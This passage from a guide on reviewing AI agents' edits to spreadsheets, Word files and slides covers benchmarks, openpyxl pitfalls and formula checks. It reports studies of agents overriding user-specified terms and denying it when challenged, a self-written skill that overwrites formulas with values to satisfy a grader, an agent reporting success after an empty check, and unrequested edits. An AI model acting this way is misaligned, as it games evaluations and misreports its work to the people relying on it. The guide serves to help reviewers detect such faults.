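- **Editing outside the request.** Rajalingham's "alteration" comes closest, but it means an accidental change that damages the model. An agent may deliberately tidy a label or update an assumption, and the new content may even be right. Whether it is an error depends on the instruction, which the workbook does not contain.

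Unrequested changes are fairly common. An AI judge in *FINCH* found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 avoided needless edits in 55.8% of workflows and Claude Opus 4.5 in 64.0%. These figures are rough because the judge scored completeness, correctness, needless edits and readability in a single pass, so a poor result on one may have affected the others.

### Omissions in the GDP.xlsx tests

The best recent evidence on omission comes from the GDP.xlsx benchmark, which Garre and colleagues released in September 2026. Its 70 tasks cover 13 fields, from construction to healthcare. Graders usually find it hard to score what an answer leaves out, so the rubrics include completeness criteria, which require every member of a set, and exclusivity criteria, which forbid anything else. The rubrics for 39 tasks contain both. Each task has about 11 criteria, and an attempt passes only if it meets all of them.

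The researchers ran 20 model configurations five times on each task, with up to an hour per attempt. Gemini 4 Argon scored highest at 38.3%, Claude Opus 5.5 followed at 30.3%, and the median was 19.3%. An attempt can fail for an omission, a wrong value or an extra item, and the researchers do not divide the failures by cause, so these scores are not omission rates. The scores also don't measure how often agents fail at ordinary questions, because the professionals who wrote the tasks started from work in which AI models had already failed them.

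The individual failures are more useful to a reviewer than the scores. In the rent task described earlier, Muse Spark 1.3 returned six correct rows but missed three tenancies listed on another tab. Checking the six rows against the workbook would not have revealed the omission. A reviewer could have caught it by identifying which tab held the evidence for each of the question's two conditions.

The researchers examined four failed attempts, all of which missed evidence in the file. GPT 6 Astra listed only three of the eight codes for housebound patients in a clinical data dictionary, though it gave the right value for each of the three. Gemini 3.8 Flash named the wrong electrical cabinet in an equipment register because the right one was labelled only in a diagram pasted onto a sheet. Four examples are too few to show how common each cause is, but they show where to look for similar errors.

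A likely reason for such misses is that agents load a workbook into a table in code, which keeps the values but drops the comments, colours and drawings. Of the 70 tasks, 21 depended on layout or features of that sort. Garre and colleagues point out that a few lines of Python can list every tab, comment, filter and embedded image. The agents could have run such code, and a recipient can run it too.

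### Matching the error to a check

The table below pairs each kind of error with a check of the place where that error leaves evidence. The pairings are based on this reasoning, not on measured detection rates, which also differ by kind of error.

| Kind of error | Trace it leaves | Check most likely to show it |
|---|---|---|
| Figure copied from the wrong row, column or year | A plausible constant that differs from the source | Compare the cell with the source document |
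| Short range or wrong reference | The formula text, which often differs from its neighbours | Trace the references and compare formulas along the row |
| Wrong sign | A formula or constant with the sign reversed, and totals that do not agree | Use an integrity check between figures that must agree |
| Mixed units | Values that are too large or small by a factor such as 1,000 | Compare the units in the labels and sources |
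| Wrong method or definition | Often none, because the formulas are consistent | Ask someone who knows the subject to compare the method with the request |
| Missing row, cost or condition | Nothing in the answer, but evidence on another tab or in the source | List every tab, comment, filter and image, then match them to each part of the request |
| Hardcoded value in place of a formula | A constant where a formula should be | Change an input and see whether the result moves |
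| Constant inside a formula | A number in the formula text | Search the formulas for typed numbers |
| Invented input | A constant with no source | Ask for the origin of every input |
| Out-of-date input | An old date beside the figure, or no date at all | Look up the current value |
| Unrequested change | A difference from the original file | Compare the two files cell by cell |
| Formula that cannot calculate | An error value, sometimes only after recalculation | Recalculate the file and search for error values |

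## Comparing the returned file with the original

A reader can't detect an unrequested change from the edited file alone, because only the original shows what a cell or sentence used to contain. Anyone who kept the original can find the change by comparing the two versions.

Wu and Wu (2026), in *The Last Mile Is the File*, tested agents on 170 Office editing tasks and distinguished under-editing, which omits a change the request requires, from over-editing, which alters content the request does not cover. In one task, a workbook gives California's electricity total for January 2024 as 20,705,477 megawatt-hours, while the approved figure is 20,075,477. The agent has to correct the workbook, a chart in a slide deck and the conclusions that rest on the total, while leaving the raw records, the other states and the other months unchanged. A recipient who checks only the corrected cell can't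 tell whether the agent missed one of the other corrections or changed something it should have left alone.

### How unrequested changes arise

Some agents change one sentence by having the model rewrite the whole document, which can introduce slight changes to any other sentence. A tool that replaces only the specified text avoids this risk because the model doesn't rewrite the rest of the file.

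Scripts can also change more than intended. A script that fills a formula down to row 500 will overwrite any notes that start at row 490. In Word, many paragraphs can share one style, so a script that edits the style to fix one heading changes every heading that uses it.

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of damage on 280 formatting edits in real Word documents, each to a single object such as a table or a header. When Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.6 had to work out the right format from the rest of the document, it left everything else intact in 89.6% of the tasks, so about one file in ten came back with a change somewhere else. Common faults were altered text, formatting that spread to unrelated objects and changes to the structure of other objects. The sample instruction in the paper includes a requirement to keep all text exactly the same, so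 a warning in the request does not replace comparing the files.

Some of the agents unpacked the Word file, edited the XML inside it and repacked it. An XML library can rename labels in one place while other parts of the file still use the old names. Word may then refuse to open the file, or open it and silently discard the edits.

An agent can also make the requested change correctly while altering something out of sight. In Wu and Wu's 50 easiest tasks, Codex got every requested change right, but in eight workbooks a hidden sheet called Lists came back visible. That hardly matters if the sheet holds the options for a menu, but it is serious if the sheet holds salaries and the workbook is about to go to a client.

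### What openpyxl drops on saving

The openpyxl library reads a file into its own objects and writes a new file from them when it saves, so any parts it has no object for are lost. This rebuilds the whole workbook even if the agent changed only one cell.

According to the *Tutorial* in the openpyxl library's documentation, a workbook loses its shapes when a script opens it and saves it under the same name. It also loses its macros unless the script turns on the `keep_vba` option, which is off by default. Formatting applied to only part of a cell's text, such as one bold word, is lost too unless the script sets an option to keep it.

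An older openpyxl documentation page, *Charts*, warned that charts in existing workbooks would be lost, and people still repeat the warning. The later source code reads charts and images, and warns only that other shapes and drawings will be lost. But a chart that survives may still be damaged. Pinnow, in *Title of existing charts get broken*, reported that a script which changed one cell on the first sheet removed the chart titles on the second.

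Newer Excel features are at risk of being lost because Microsoft added them as extensions to the original file format. One user reported to openpyxl that conditional formatting, which colours cells according to their contents, survived for rules that test for a particular value but not for rules that test for specific text. Another user, in *Possibility for pass-through on non-standard data validation?*, reported losing data validation rules, which restrict what people can type into a cell, from a sheet that the script wasn't editing. After such a loss, the workbook still calculates correctly but accepts entries that the rules used to block.

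The library prints a warning when it removes a conditional format. The warning appears in the script's output rather than in the workbook, so the recipient learns of it only if the agent passes it on.

These user reports concern particular versions of openpyxl (the one on conditional formatting names 3.0.10), and a newer version may behave differently. Anyone with Python can check how openpyxl affects a given workbook by opening the original, saving it under a new name without editing it, and comparing the two files. The new name matters because openpyxl overwrites an existing file without warning.

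### Twenty edits in a row: DELEGATE-52

Losses of this kind occur even when the model does nothing wrong. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measures the damage that models themselves do over a long series of edits. Its benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles, crystallography files and Python code. Each of the benchmark's 310 work environments contains a real document of roughly 2,000 to 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), five to ten editing tasks, and some related documents that the tasks don't require.

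Writing a correct answer for every edit in 52 fields would have been very expensive, so the researchers used edits that can be undone. In one environment, the model splits a non-profit organisation's ledger into a separate file for each expense category. A new session with no memory of the first then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. If *s* is the original document, *f* the edit and *g* its reverse, a perfect model gives *g*(*f*(*s*)) = *s*, and any difference from the original is damage. Ten round trips in a row make 20 edits.

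A separate program for each field scores the damage. The one for recipes extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and weights them 40%, 40% and 20%. Writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g is not penalised, but changing 200 g to 800 g is penalised heavily. On the harder cases, none of the general similarity measures tested, including GPT-5.4 as a judge, accounted for even a quarter of the variation in the specialised scores.

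The three best models in the study scored as follows, with 100 meaning that the document came back intact:

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Average | 95.1 | 81.8 | 75.2 |

The last figure is the source of the widely quoted claim that the best models corrupt 25% of a document. The average loss across all 19 models was 50%. Losses varied widely by field. Seventeen of the 19 models preserved Python code almost perfectly, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% or more in only 11 of the 52 fields.

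Most round trips did little harm and a few did a great deal, so the slow, steady decline in the averages doesn't describe individual documents. About 80% of the total loss came from single round trips that lowered the score by at least ten points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one such failure in 38% of its runs, and GPT-5.4 in 55%. Five clean edits are therefore weak evidence that the sixth will be clean, and a recipient should compare the files after every edit, not only the first few.

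Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors, so checking that the document still has the same number of pages or rows would miss much of the damage. Models also did more damage to longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Tasks that reorganised a whole document, such as splitting and merging, did more harm than local changes to the text.

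After 20 edits, four GPT models scored about six points lower on average with tools for reading files, writing files and running code than without them. For GPT-5.4 the gap was three points.

### Objections to the 25% figure

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI tools, disputed the paper's result on tools in a Hacker News discussion, *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*. The study's harness, the software that gives a model its tools, had one tool for reading a file and another for writing one, so a model that edited a file with them still rewrote all of it. Coding agents in everyday use have commands that instead replace or insert a specific piece of text.

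The objection is reasonable, and some evidence in the paper supports it. The models could have made targeted edits by running code, but GPT-4.1 used code for only 10% of its edits. GPT-5.4 did so for 45%, and it lost much less from using tools. The study did not test a harness with proper editing commands, so it can't show how much of the 25% would remain with one.

DELEGATE-52 also contains only plain-text formats, not Excel or Word files, so it doesn't test formulas, hidden sheets or charts. It also can't show whether a library drops macros or validation rules, because text files don't have them.

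The round trips are artificial too, since people don't normally split a ledger and merge it again ten times without looking at it. Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures how well content survives, not how well the model carried out each edit, and that they can't tell whether the edit or its reversal caused a loss. They also found that the model carried out only part of the instruction in about one step in six, which left less to undo and may have made the scores too high.

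Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) responds to critics of the research. It describes the benchmark as a stress test with limited human checking between steps, using a simplified harness that does not represent production systems. According to the notes, production systems can reduce the damage by checking their own work and using specialised tools. The notes still give a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models and treat reliable long delegation as an unsolved problem.

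Nobody seems to have published a rerun with newer models. They would probably do better, since scores rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, versions 16 months apart. The 25% is best read as a result for early 2026 under harsh conditions.

Later tests on Office files show that the underlying problem persists. On Wu and Wu's medium-difficulty tasks, Codex (run in September 2026) met every requirement for the requested content in 49 of 70 cases, but five of those 49 still failed for another reason, such as a change elsewhere. On the hardest tasks, which link a workbook, a presentation and a Word document, none of the three agents tested fully passed any of the 50. Wu and Wu caution that no human has validated their automatic checks and that some are too strict. One check rejected a chart value of 20.075477 million because the reference answer had rounded it to 20.0755 million.

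*DocOps* (2026) has evidence for both sides of the argument about DELEGATE-52. The choice of harness made a large difference, as Willison would expect. The best combination, GPT-5.5 in Codex with added instructions for document work, passed 67.1% of tasks. But most agents did fairly well on small edits and much worse on tasks with many dependent steps.

### Comparing two workbooks

The comparison needs an untouched copy of the original and a short list, written before the new file is opened, of the cells the request covers and the results that should change because of it. The list is necessary because Excel recalculates automatically, so one legitimate change to an input can alter hundreds of results.

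Suppose a recipient asks an agent to cut the growth rate in the example workbook from 5% to 4%. The agent does so but also lowers the cost ratio from 60% to 58%, perhaps because a document it had read gave the newer figure. A comparison of displayed values finds 16 differences, in the two inputs and all 14 formula cells on the Model sheet. A comparison of formulas and typed constants finds only the two changed inputs.

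| Cell | Before | After | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Inputs!B2` (growth) | 5% | 4% | Requested |
| `Inputs!B3` (cost ratio) | 60% | 58% | Not requested |
| `Model!F2` (revenue) | 431.0125 | 424.6464 | Follows from the lower growth |
| `Model!F4` (profit) | 172.405 | 178.3515 | Should be 169.8586 |

Comparing contents first finds the cause quickly and exposes a formula that the agent has replaced with a number. Values still need a separate comparison, because a result can change while its formula stays the same, for instance when the formula depends on a linked workbook.

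A good way to compare values is to make the requested change by hand in a copy of the original and compare the agent's file with that copy. The legitimate effects of the lower growth rate then appear in both files, so in the example they differ only in the cost ratio and the ten cells in the cost and profit rows. This works well for small requests, but a large one would mean redoing the agent's work.

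Both files need a full recalculation in Excel before anyone compares values, since openpyxl leaves stored values empty. A comparison script has to load each workbook twice, once for the formulas and once for the stored values.

Formatting is worth checking in a separate pass, because a changed number format can make 4.6% appear as 5%. Many financial models also use blue type to mark the cells that a user may change, so if the agent resets the colours, the next person may overwrite a formula by mistake.

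The last pass covers everything outside the visible cells:

- **Visibility:** hidden sheets, rows and columns, and active filters
- **Structure:** sheet order, merged cells, tables, named ranges and links to other workbooks
- **Rules:** data validation, conditional formatting and sheet protection
- **Objects:** charts with their titles, images, shapes, comments and macros

Because openpyxl can't read the shapes in the original, a script that relies on it will find none in either file and miss any that were lost. Looking inside the files avoids this problem. An Excel workbook is a ZIP archive, and any program that opens ZIP files will show its parts, including folders for charts and drawings and a file called `vbaProject.bin` if the workbook has macros. Counting the parts of each kind is more useful than matching their names, because programs often renumber them. Validation and formatting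 rules are stored inside each sheet's file, so counting parts won't show whether any are missing. In Excel, the Conditional Formatting Rules Manager lists the formatting rules, and the Go To Special command finds the cells that have validation.

People who don't write scripts can use Spreadsheet Compare, a Microsoft program that comes with some business editions of Office. It lists differences between two workbooks, with separate categories for typed values, calculated values, formulas and formats.

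Inserted rows cause most of the false alarms. If an agent adds a Marketing row above Cost on the Model sheet, Cost moves from row 3 to row 4 and Profit from row 4 to row 5. A program that compares cells by address then reports every row from row 3 down as changed. The simplest remedy is to insert an empty row at the same place in a copy of the original. Excel shifts the cells and adjusts every reference to them, so the rows in the two files match up again.

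This method also finds a serious error that occurs when openpyxl inserts a row. The library moves the cells but doesn't adjust the formulas, so six formulas on the Model sheet would use the wrong row. The formula for first-quarter profit would still be `=B2-B3`, but B3 would now hold marketing instead of cost.

If the agent has sorted the rows, the comparison has to match them by an identifier, such as an invoice number, instead of by position. Duplicate or missing identifiers need to be dealt with first, because they can cause the wrong rows to be matched.

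### Comparing reports and slides

Word's Compare command marks the differences between two versions of a document as tracked changes, including those in footnotes, headers and tables. This is safer than relying on tracked changes in the returned file, because Word records changes only when the feature is on, and an agent that edits the file through code may leave no record.

Comparing pictures of the pages is a poor alternative. Ding and colleagues gave images of Word pages before and after a formatting change to GPT-5.5, with a checklist of 81 properties that might differ. The model found only about a third of the changes and often missed differences in fonts and spacing.

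Heavy rewording makes a word-by-word comparison hard to read, and a wrong number can hide among dozens of harmless edits. A list of every number, date and name in each version helps. Suppose a report contains this passage:

> The forecast puts annual revenue at $431.0 million and costs at $258.6 million, which leaves a profit of $172.4 million. Maria Keller will present it to the board on 12 January.

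The recipient asks for a shorter version, and the agent returns this:

> Maria Keller will present the forecast to the board on 12 January: revenue of $431.0 million, costs of $258.6 million and a profit of $174.2 million.

The new sentence reads well, and Word marks most of it as changed. The lists show the problem at once:

| Item | Times in original | Times in new version |
|---|---|---|
| $431.0 million | 1 | 1 |
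| $258.6 million | 1 | 1 |
| $172.4 million | 1 | 0 |
| $174.2 million | 0 | 1 |
| Maria Keller | 1 | 1 |
| 12 January | 1 | 1 |

Two digits have changed places. Subtracting costs from revenue gives 172.4, so the original was right. Shortening a passage should never create a new number, so any item with a zero in the "original" column is worth investigating.

Comparing lists of the numbers in each file can miss errors. If the agent had swapped the revenue and cost figures, every count would still match, so the lists should show each number with a few words of its context. Rounding and changes of unit also produce differences that are not errors, such as "$0.43 billion" for "$431.0 million".

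Conditions written in words also need the ordinary comparison. In one of Wu and Wu's tasks, an agent had to change a payment deadline in a document to 30 days after acceptance. It put in the right number but dropped the requirement that the supplier first provide a valid invoice. A list of numbers would show only the change the user had asked for.

A chart in a presentation usually has its own workbook with a copy of the data, so an agent can correct a figure in the slide's text and leave the old one in the chart, or the reverse. The comparison should therefore include the chart's data as well as the text, on every slide. The checker in *EditPPT* (2026) looks for added, deleted or altered shapes throughout the file and counts any unauthorised change on a slide the request didn't cover as over-editing.

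### When the comparison comes up clean

Comparing the two files shows what changed, but not whether a requested change is correct, and it misses errors that were already in the original. If someone asks for a new total and the agent writes `=SUM(B2:D2)`, one column short, the comparison will show only the requested change.

A comparison can also miss a change that should have happened and didn't. Wu and Wu asked an agent to update a report so that flights 15 minutes late or more would count as delayed. The agent changed the rule, but the summary and timeline still described a flight that was exactly 15 minutes late as on time. Those passages were identical in both versions, so no comparison tool would mark them. A reviewer would find them only by using the list of expected changes written beforehand.

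When an agent creates a file from scratch, there is no original to compare it with. The closest substitute is the user's instructions, which models can depart from without saying so. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 business requests, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often the draft silently weakened or changed what the user had specified. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 42.8% of the requests, Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, and the other 13 models together in 5.8%. These rates depend on the mix of requests. In legal work, the two Claude models did so in 70.8% of requests and the others in 19.9%.

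A recipient can guard against this by listing each term in the instruction and checking that it appears in the draft, word for word where the wording matters. Asking the agent is less reliable. When AlShikh challenged 65 of the Claude overrides, the model's replies acknowledged in 75.4% of cases that it had substituted its own judgement. In another 20.0%, they deflected, denied the edit or kept the added caveats.

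## Checking that formulas are live and point to the right cells

Comparing a workbook with the original shows which cells an agent changed, but not whether a new formula works, and a workbook built from scratch has no original. In both cases the recipient has to check that the formulas are live, meaning that they recalculate when their inputs change, and that they refer to the right cells.

### Why agents leave numbers where formulas belong

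Many agents do their arithmetic outside the spreadsheet. For example, a script might load the quarterly figures into Python, add them up to get 431.0125, and write that number into F2. Writing `=SUM(B2:E2)` instead would also take one line, but openpyxl stores the formula without calculating it, so the agent would have no result to check or to quote in its covering message.

Some tests reward agents for entering values instead of formulas. In *EFFICIENTSKILL*, Shah, Badhe and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for a type of task, and revise them after seeing which attempts had failed on the forum questions in SpreadsheetBench. The skill it produced for its own use tells the agent to write values even if the user asks how to write a formula, and to overwrite any formulas already in the target area. The skill explains that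 the grader would read a formula with no stored result as an empty cell. Opus 5.5 passed 88.6% of the held-out tasks with this skill, but in a budget the same instructions would replace formulas with numbers that don't update when the inputs change.

A constant is also easier to write than a correct reference. An agent has to find the cell that holds the cost ratio to write `Inputs!$B$3`, but typing 0.6 gives the same answer until somebody changes the assumption. Ian Schnoor, executive director of the Financial Modeling Institute, has tested agents in Excel. He warns in *AI in Excel* (2026), an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW, that an agent will take any shortcut available and may put a "dead number" where the user needed a formula. Working inside Excel doesn't prevent this, since the add-ins tested in *MBABench* also tended to type in values, most of them correct.

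### What openpyxl reads and writes

A third cause of frozen numbers is openpyxl's `data_only` option. According to openpyxl's documentation, a script that opens a workbook gets the formula from a formula cell by default, or the value Excel last stored if the option is on. It can't get both from one loaded copy.

The table follows F2 on the Model sheet through three ways of opening and saving the file.

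| What the script does | F2 in the script | F2 in the saved file |
|---|---|---|
| Opens the file from Excel normally, then saves it | `=SUM(B2:E2)` | The formula, with no stored value |
| Opens the file from Excel with `data_only=True`, then saves it | 431.0125 | The number 431.0125, with no formula |
| Opens the file from the first row with `data_only=True`, then saves it | Nothing | An empty cell |

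In the first case the formula survives, but any program that reads stored values finds none. One user reported this in *Formulas are becoming blank*, on openpyxl's issue tracker. After the user's script changed two cells on one tab and saved a new file, the data library pandas read the formulas on another tab as missing values, although it had read the original file correctly.

The second case is more dangerous because the sheet still looks right. Suppose the script opens the workbook with `data_only=True`, raises growth on the Inputs sheet from 5% to 6% and saves. Inputs now shows 6%, but Model still has the results calculated at 5%, stored as typed numbers. All 14 formulas are gone, including those in rows the user never mentioned. In *please support access to the precomputed value and the formula simultaneously*, also on the issue tracker, a user who needed the results to choose number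 formats lost formulas the same way and asked for a way to read both results and formulas.

The usual remedy is to open the file twice, read results from one copy and save only the other. The skill that Shah and colleagues' method produced for Gemini 3.8 Flash includes this rule. The only way for a recipient to tell from the finished file whether the agent followed it is to look for the formulas that should be there.

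### Recalculating before reading any result

Until a spreadsheet program recalculates the file, the numbers shown may be outdated, missing or calculated by another program. An email preview, or Excel's Protected View for downloaded files, can show blanks or zeros for formulas that have no stored values.

Stored values that look right may not come from a spreadsheet program. In *SKILLFLOW* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), agents write skills from their own experience. After a task on hospital bed capacity, one agent wrote that confusing formulas with values was the most common cause of failure. Its solution was to calculate each formula's expected result in Python and insert that number into the file as the stored value. If the agent gets the formula wrong but the Python right, the file could contain `=SUM(B2:D2)` with a stored value of 431.0125. A program that reads stored values will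 find the right total, but Excel will show 315.25 once it recalculates.

In Excel for Windows, Ctrl+Alt+F9 recalculates every formula in the open workbooks, even those not marked as out of date. The free office suite LibreOffice can also recalculate a workbook, although it doesn't support every Excel function. Keeping an untouched copy makes it possible to compare the stored values before and after recalculation. The results of functions such as `TODAY` and `RAND` are expected to change, but any other difference means that the original file contained results its formulas don't produce.

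Error values often appear at this point. A script must use English function names, according to openpyxl's *Simple usage*, so a script that writes the German `SUMME` for a user in Germany will produce a cell showing `#NAME?`.

A recalculation without errors proves little by itself, because a file with no formulas also produces no errors. *Skill Transfer* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces part of Anthropic's skill for Excel files, which tells agents to use formulas for all calculations and to recalculate every file that contains them. In one of the paper's test cases, the recalculation script reported success, with no errors and no formulas. This was acceptable because the user had asked for fixed sums. The same report on a forecast would mean that nothing in it was live, so the number of formulas matters as much as the number of errors.

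In seven other failed attempts, GPT-4.1 mini did little checking beyond the recalculation. In one, it inspected cells D4 to G4 when the results belonged in D3 to G3. In another, it ran a check that printed nothing, then reported success. Lan and colleagues' revised skill makes the agent reopen the saved file twice, once for formulas and once for values, and look at the first, last and borderline cells it edited.

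### References that point to the wrong cell

A formula can be live and still use the wrong data. The best-known cause is missing dollar signs, which held revenue at 105 in an earlier example. But *MBABench* points out that a reference without them isn't always a fault, since a formula that nobody will copy works with or without them.

Agents that write formulas by script can make the opposite mistake. Excel shifts relative references when a person copies a cell, but a script that writes the same text into several cells leaves the references unchanged. openpyxl's *Parsing Formulas* describes a tool that makes the shift. Without it, copying the text of C2 into D2 and E2 puts `=B2*(1+Inputs!$B$2)` in all three cells. Each shows 105, and the year's revenue comes to 415. Missing dollar signs produced the same wrong total earlier, so you can't tell from the total which mistake the agent made.

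A range that stops short or starts one period off may still give the right answer. In *MBABench*, a Claude agent had to add up four quarters of earnings for each quarter in a table, but its window was one quarter off. The quarterly figures were so close together that the final answer still matched the expected one. To find this kind of error, a reviewer has to compare the first and last cells of the range with the period in the heading.

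If a total in row 10 reads `=SUM(B5:B9)`, a new row inserted just above it falls outside the range. Excel sometimes extends the range when a person types into the new row, but not always. According to *MBABench-2.0*, GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT for Excel often built totals like this. Leaving an empty row above the total and including it in the range prevents the problem.

The other way involves an address that Excel can't adjust. When someone inserts a row above row 3 on the Inputs sheet, Excel changes `$B$3` to `$B$4` in formulas that refer to that cell, since dollar signs affect only copying. It doesn't change an address written as text, as in `INDIRECT("Inputs!B3")`. If the cost formulas use `INDIRECT` and someone inserts a tax rate of 25% above the cost ratio, the formulas treat 25% as the cost ratio, and the year's profit rises from 172.405 to about 323.26. Ordinary references go wrong in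 the same way if a script inserts the row with openpyxl, as in the earlier example of the Marketing row.

Lookups depend on positions too. Suppose a price list has product codes in column A, 2025 prices in B and 2026 prices in C. The formula `=VLOOKUP("K7",A2:C90,3,FALSE)` finds K7 in column A and returns the 2026 price from the third column. If someone inserts a supplier column after the codes, Excel widens the range to column D but leaves the 3 unchanged, so the formula returns the 2025 price.

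Combining `INDEX` and `MATCH` avoids the column number, but the two ranges have to start in the same row. `=INDEX(C2:C90,MATCH("K7",A3:A90,0))` returns the price of the product one row above K7. All of these results look like prices, so the reliable check is to pick one code, find its row by eye and compare the price under the correct heading with the formula's result.

Deleting the Inputs sheet in Excel makes the formulas that used it return `#REF!`, which is easy to see unless an `IFERROR` hides it. Deleting it with openpyxl leaves the sheet's name in the formulas as text. If an agent then builds a new sheet with the same name, the formulas use whatever is now in the old cells. For example, if the new Inputs sheet reverses the original order, with the cost ratio in B2 and growth in B3, revenue grows by 60% a quarter and reaches 925.6 for the year. A reader would notice that, but probably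 not a swap between two rates of 4% and 5%.

References to other workbooks contain the file's name in square brackets, so searching the formulas for an opening bracket finds most of them. These references can keep showing an old figure long after the other file has moved or changed.

Schnoor reports that when he asked an agent for a formula to handle 1,000 rows of data, it filled the column with 1,000 different formulas, each containing hardcoded values. Nobody could copy or reuse them. Such a column may be correct when the agent creates it, but a reviewer has to read all 1,000 formulas instead of reading one and confirming that the rest match. His examples come from trials on a webcast, so we can't tell from them how often this happens. He also found that the same request could produce a different solution each time, so one well-built workbook is little evidence that the next will be well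 built.

### Reading the formulas and tracing the result

After the recalculation, the quickest check is to list the constants in areas that should hold formulas. In Excel, a reviewer selects B2 to F4 on the Model sheet, opens Go To Special and chooses Constants, with only Numbers ticked. In a sound file, this selects only the opening revenue in B2. If an agent has pasted 115.7625 into E2, it also selects E2. The command misses constants inside formulas, such as the 1.05 in `=D2*1.05`, which a reviewer can find only by reading the formulas.

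Excel's R1C1 notation lets a reviewer check a sheet without reading every formula. It is available under the formula options and describes relative references by their distance from the current cell. In this notation C2, D2 and E2 all read `=RC[-1]*(1+Inputs!R2C2)`, meaning the cell one column to the left multiplied by one plus the growth rate. Copied formulas have identical text, so only four of the 14 formulas on the Model sheet are distinct. The reviewer reads one formula from each block and investigates any cell that differs from its neighbours. Software can also make this comparison.

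The next step is to trace the result back to the inputs. Excel's Trace Precedents command draws arrows from the cells that a formula uses. From the year's profit in F4, the arrows lead back to F2 and F3, then to the quarters and finally to the Inputs sheet. They stop at E2 because it holds a pasted number, which has no precedents.

Tracing from the inputs towards the result finds inputs that no formula uses, so changing them has no effect. Trace Dependents on the growth rate, for example, should lead to C2, D2 and E2. Agents sometimes create unused inputs by building an assumptions sheet and then typing the same numbers into the formulas.

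### Changing an input

Changing one input tests many formula paths at once, whereas tracing every path in a large model takes too long. The reviewer works in a copy, writes down the expected result, changes the input and compares. The expected result must be calculated outside the workbook. For example, if first-quarter revenue is 100 and the growth rate is changed to 8% a quarter, the year's revenue should be 100 × (1 + 1.08 + 1.08² + 1.08³), or 450.6112.

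The table shows the year's revenue in F2 for a sound file and for three faulty ones.

| Version of the file | Growth 5% | Growth 8% | Growth 0% | Growth 5%, opening revenue doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 431.0125 | 450.6112 | 400 | 862.025 |
| E2 pasted as 115.7625 | 431.0125 | 440.4025 | 415.7625 | 746.2625 |
| Dollar signs missing in C2 | 415 | 424 | 400 | 830 |
| F2 one column short | 315.25 | 324.64 | 300 | 630.5 |

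At 5% growth, every figure in the file with the pasted cell is correct, so inspecting the results can't reveal the fault. At 8%, the total is 440.4025 instead of 450.6112 because the fourth quarter still shows 115.7625 instead of 125.9712.

Checking that the total changes isn't enough, because it can change even when a formula is wrong. A reviewer who raised the growth rate and saw F2 go from 431 to 440 might well be satisfied. The fourth quarter's cost and profit are also calculated from the wrong revenue, so an integrity check that the quarterly profits add up to the profit for the year would still pass.

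A larger change to the growth rate can also make the error easier to spot. At 8% growth, the pasted figure makes revenue fall in the last quarter, from 116.64 to 115.7625, and a careful reader may notice. At 6%, revenue still rises, from 112.36 to 115.7625, and nothing looks odd.

Setting growth to zero is a convenient test because every quarter should then be 100, with no calculation needed. It exposes the pasted cell and the short total but not the missing dollar signs, because those formulas refer to blank cells, which also count as zero growth. Doubling the opening revenue should double the total. This test exposes only the pasted cell, because in the other two faulty files the total is already wrong but still doubles exactly. Changing growth to 8% and comparing the result with a calculated answer finds all three faults.

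Each input needs its own test. Raising the cost ratio from 60% to 70% cuts the profit to 129.30375 both in the file with live formulas and in the one with the pasted cell, because the pasted revenue figure is correct at 5% growth. The reviewer should restore each input before changing the next so that the effects don't mix.

In a large model, the reviewer may not be able to work out the exact figure to expect. They can still check the direction and rough size of the change, and use rules like the doubling one if the model contains no fixed amounts. Some inputs should have no effect under current conditions. A borrowing limit, for example, changes nothing while the company borrows less than the limit, so the reviewer has to lower it below the amount borrowed before concluding that it is disconnected.

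Larger changes to the inputs can also break formulas that work at the original values. In a company valuation built by Gemini 3.8 Flash for *MBABench-2.0*, one formula divided tax by income before tax. When the graders set that income to zero, the formula returned `#DIV/0!`, and the error spread to the valuation.

The start date and length of a forecast are inputs too. One task in the same benchmark asked for a daily model covering ten years, and 11 of the 14 agents that ran outside the researchers' own harness built a timeline that could only be extended or moved by manual editing. One of those 11, Claude Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's Cowork product, was the only agent to answer all 130 of the task's questions correctly.

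### When a fixed number is right

Some cells should hold constants. Last year's audited revenue, an invoice amount and the exchange rate on the day of a transaction are fixed, so a formula that could change them would be an error. The opening revenue of 100 in B2 is a constant for the same reason.

A dated snapshot is also legitimate. A board that approved a forecast in September needs to see the same forecast in December, even if the live model has changed. Someone sending figures outside the company may want to remove the formulas so the recipient can't see the calculations.

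Anthropic's original skill required agents to use formulas for every calculation. The version that Lan and colleagues adapted for GPT-5.4 mini requires formulas when the workbook should update as its source cells change. It allows fixed results when the user has explicitly asked for them, and forbids typing in a result just because it is easier. This is a good rule for recipients too, but they need to know what the request said to apply it.

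A label usually distinguishes a legitimate constant from a frozen result. If a figure is labelled "Approved forecast, fixed on 30 September 2026", the next reader knows not to expect it to change. *MBABench-2.0* reports that GPT-6 in ChatGPT Pro does something similar for inputs, adding a column that cites the source of each one and marking its own assumptions with an owner and a date. A summary sheet of typed figures with no date looks live but will be out of date after the first change to the spreadsheet model.

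Rows that mix reported and forecast figures are hard to check, because constants are correct through the last reported period and wrong after it. The headings should show where the forecast starts. If the label on E2 said that the fourth quarter had closed, a typed number there would be normal. But a reported figure rarely matches a forecast to four decimal places, and 115.7625 is exactly what 5% growth produces, so someone almost certainly pasted the formula's result.

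## Checking dates, numbers and identifiers

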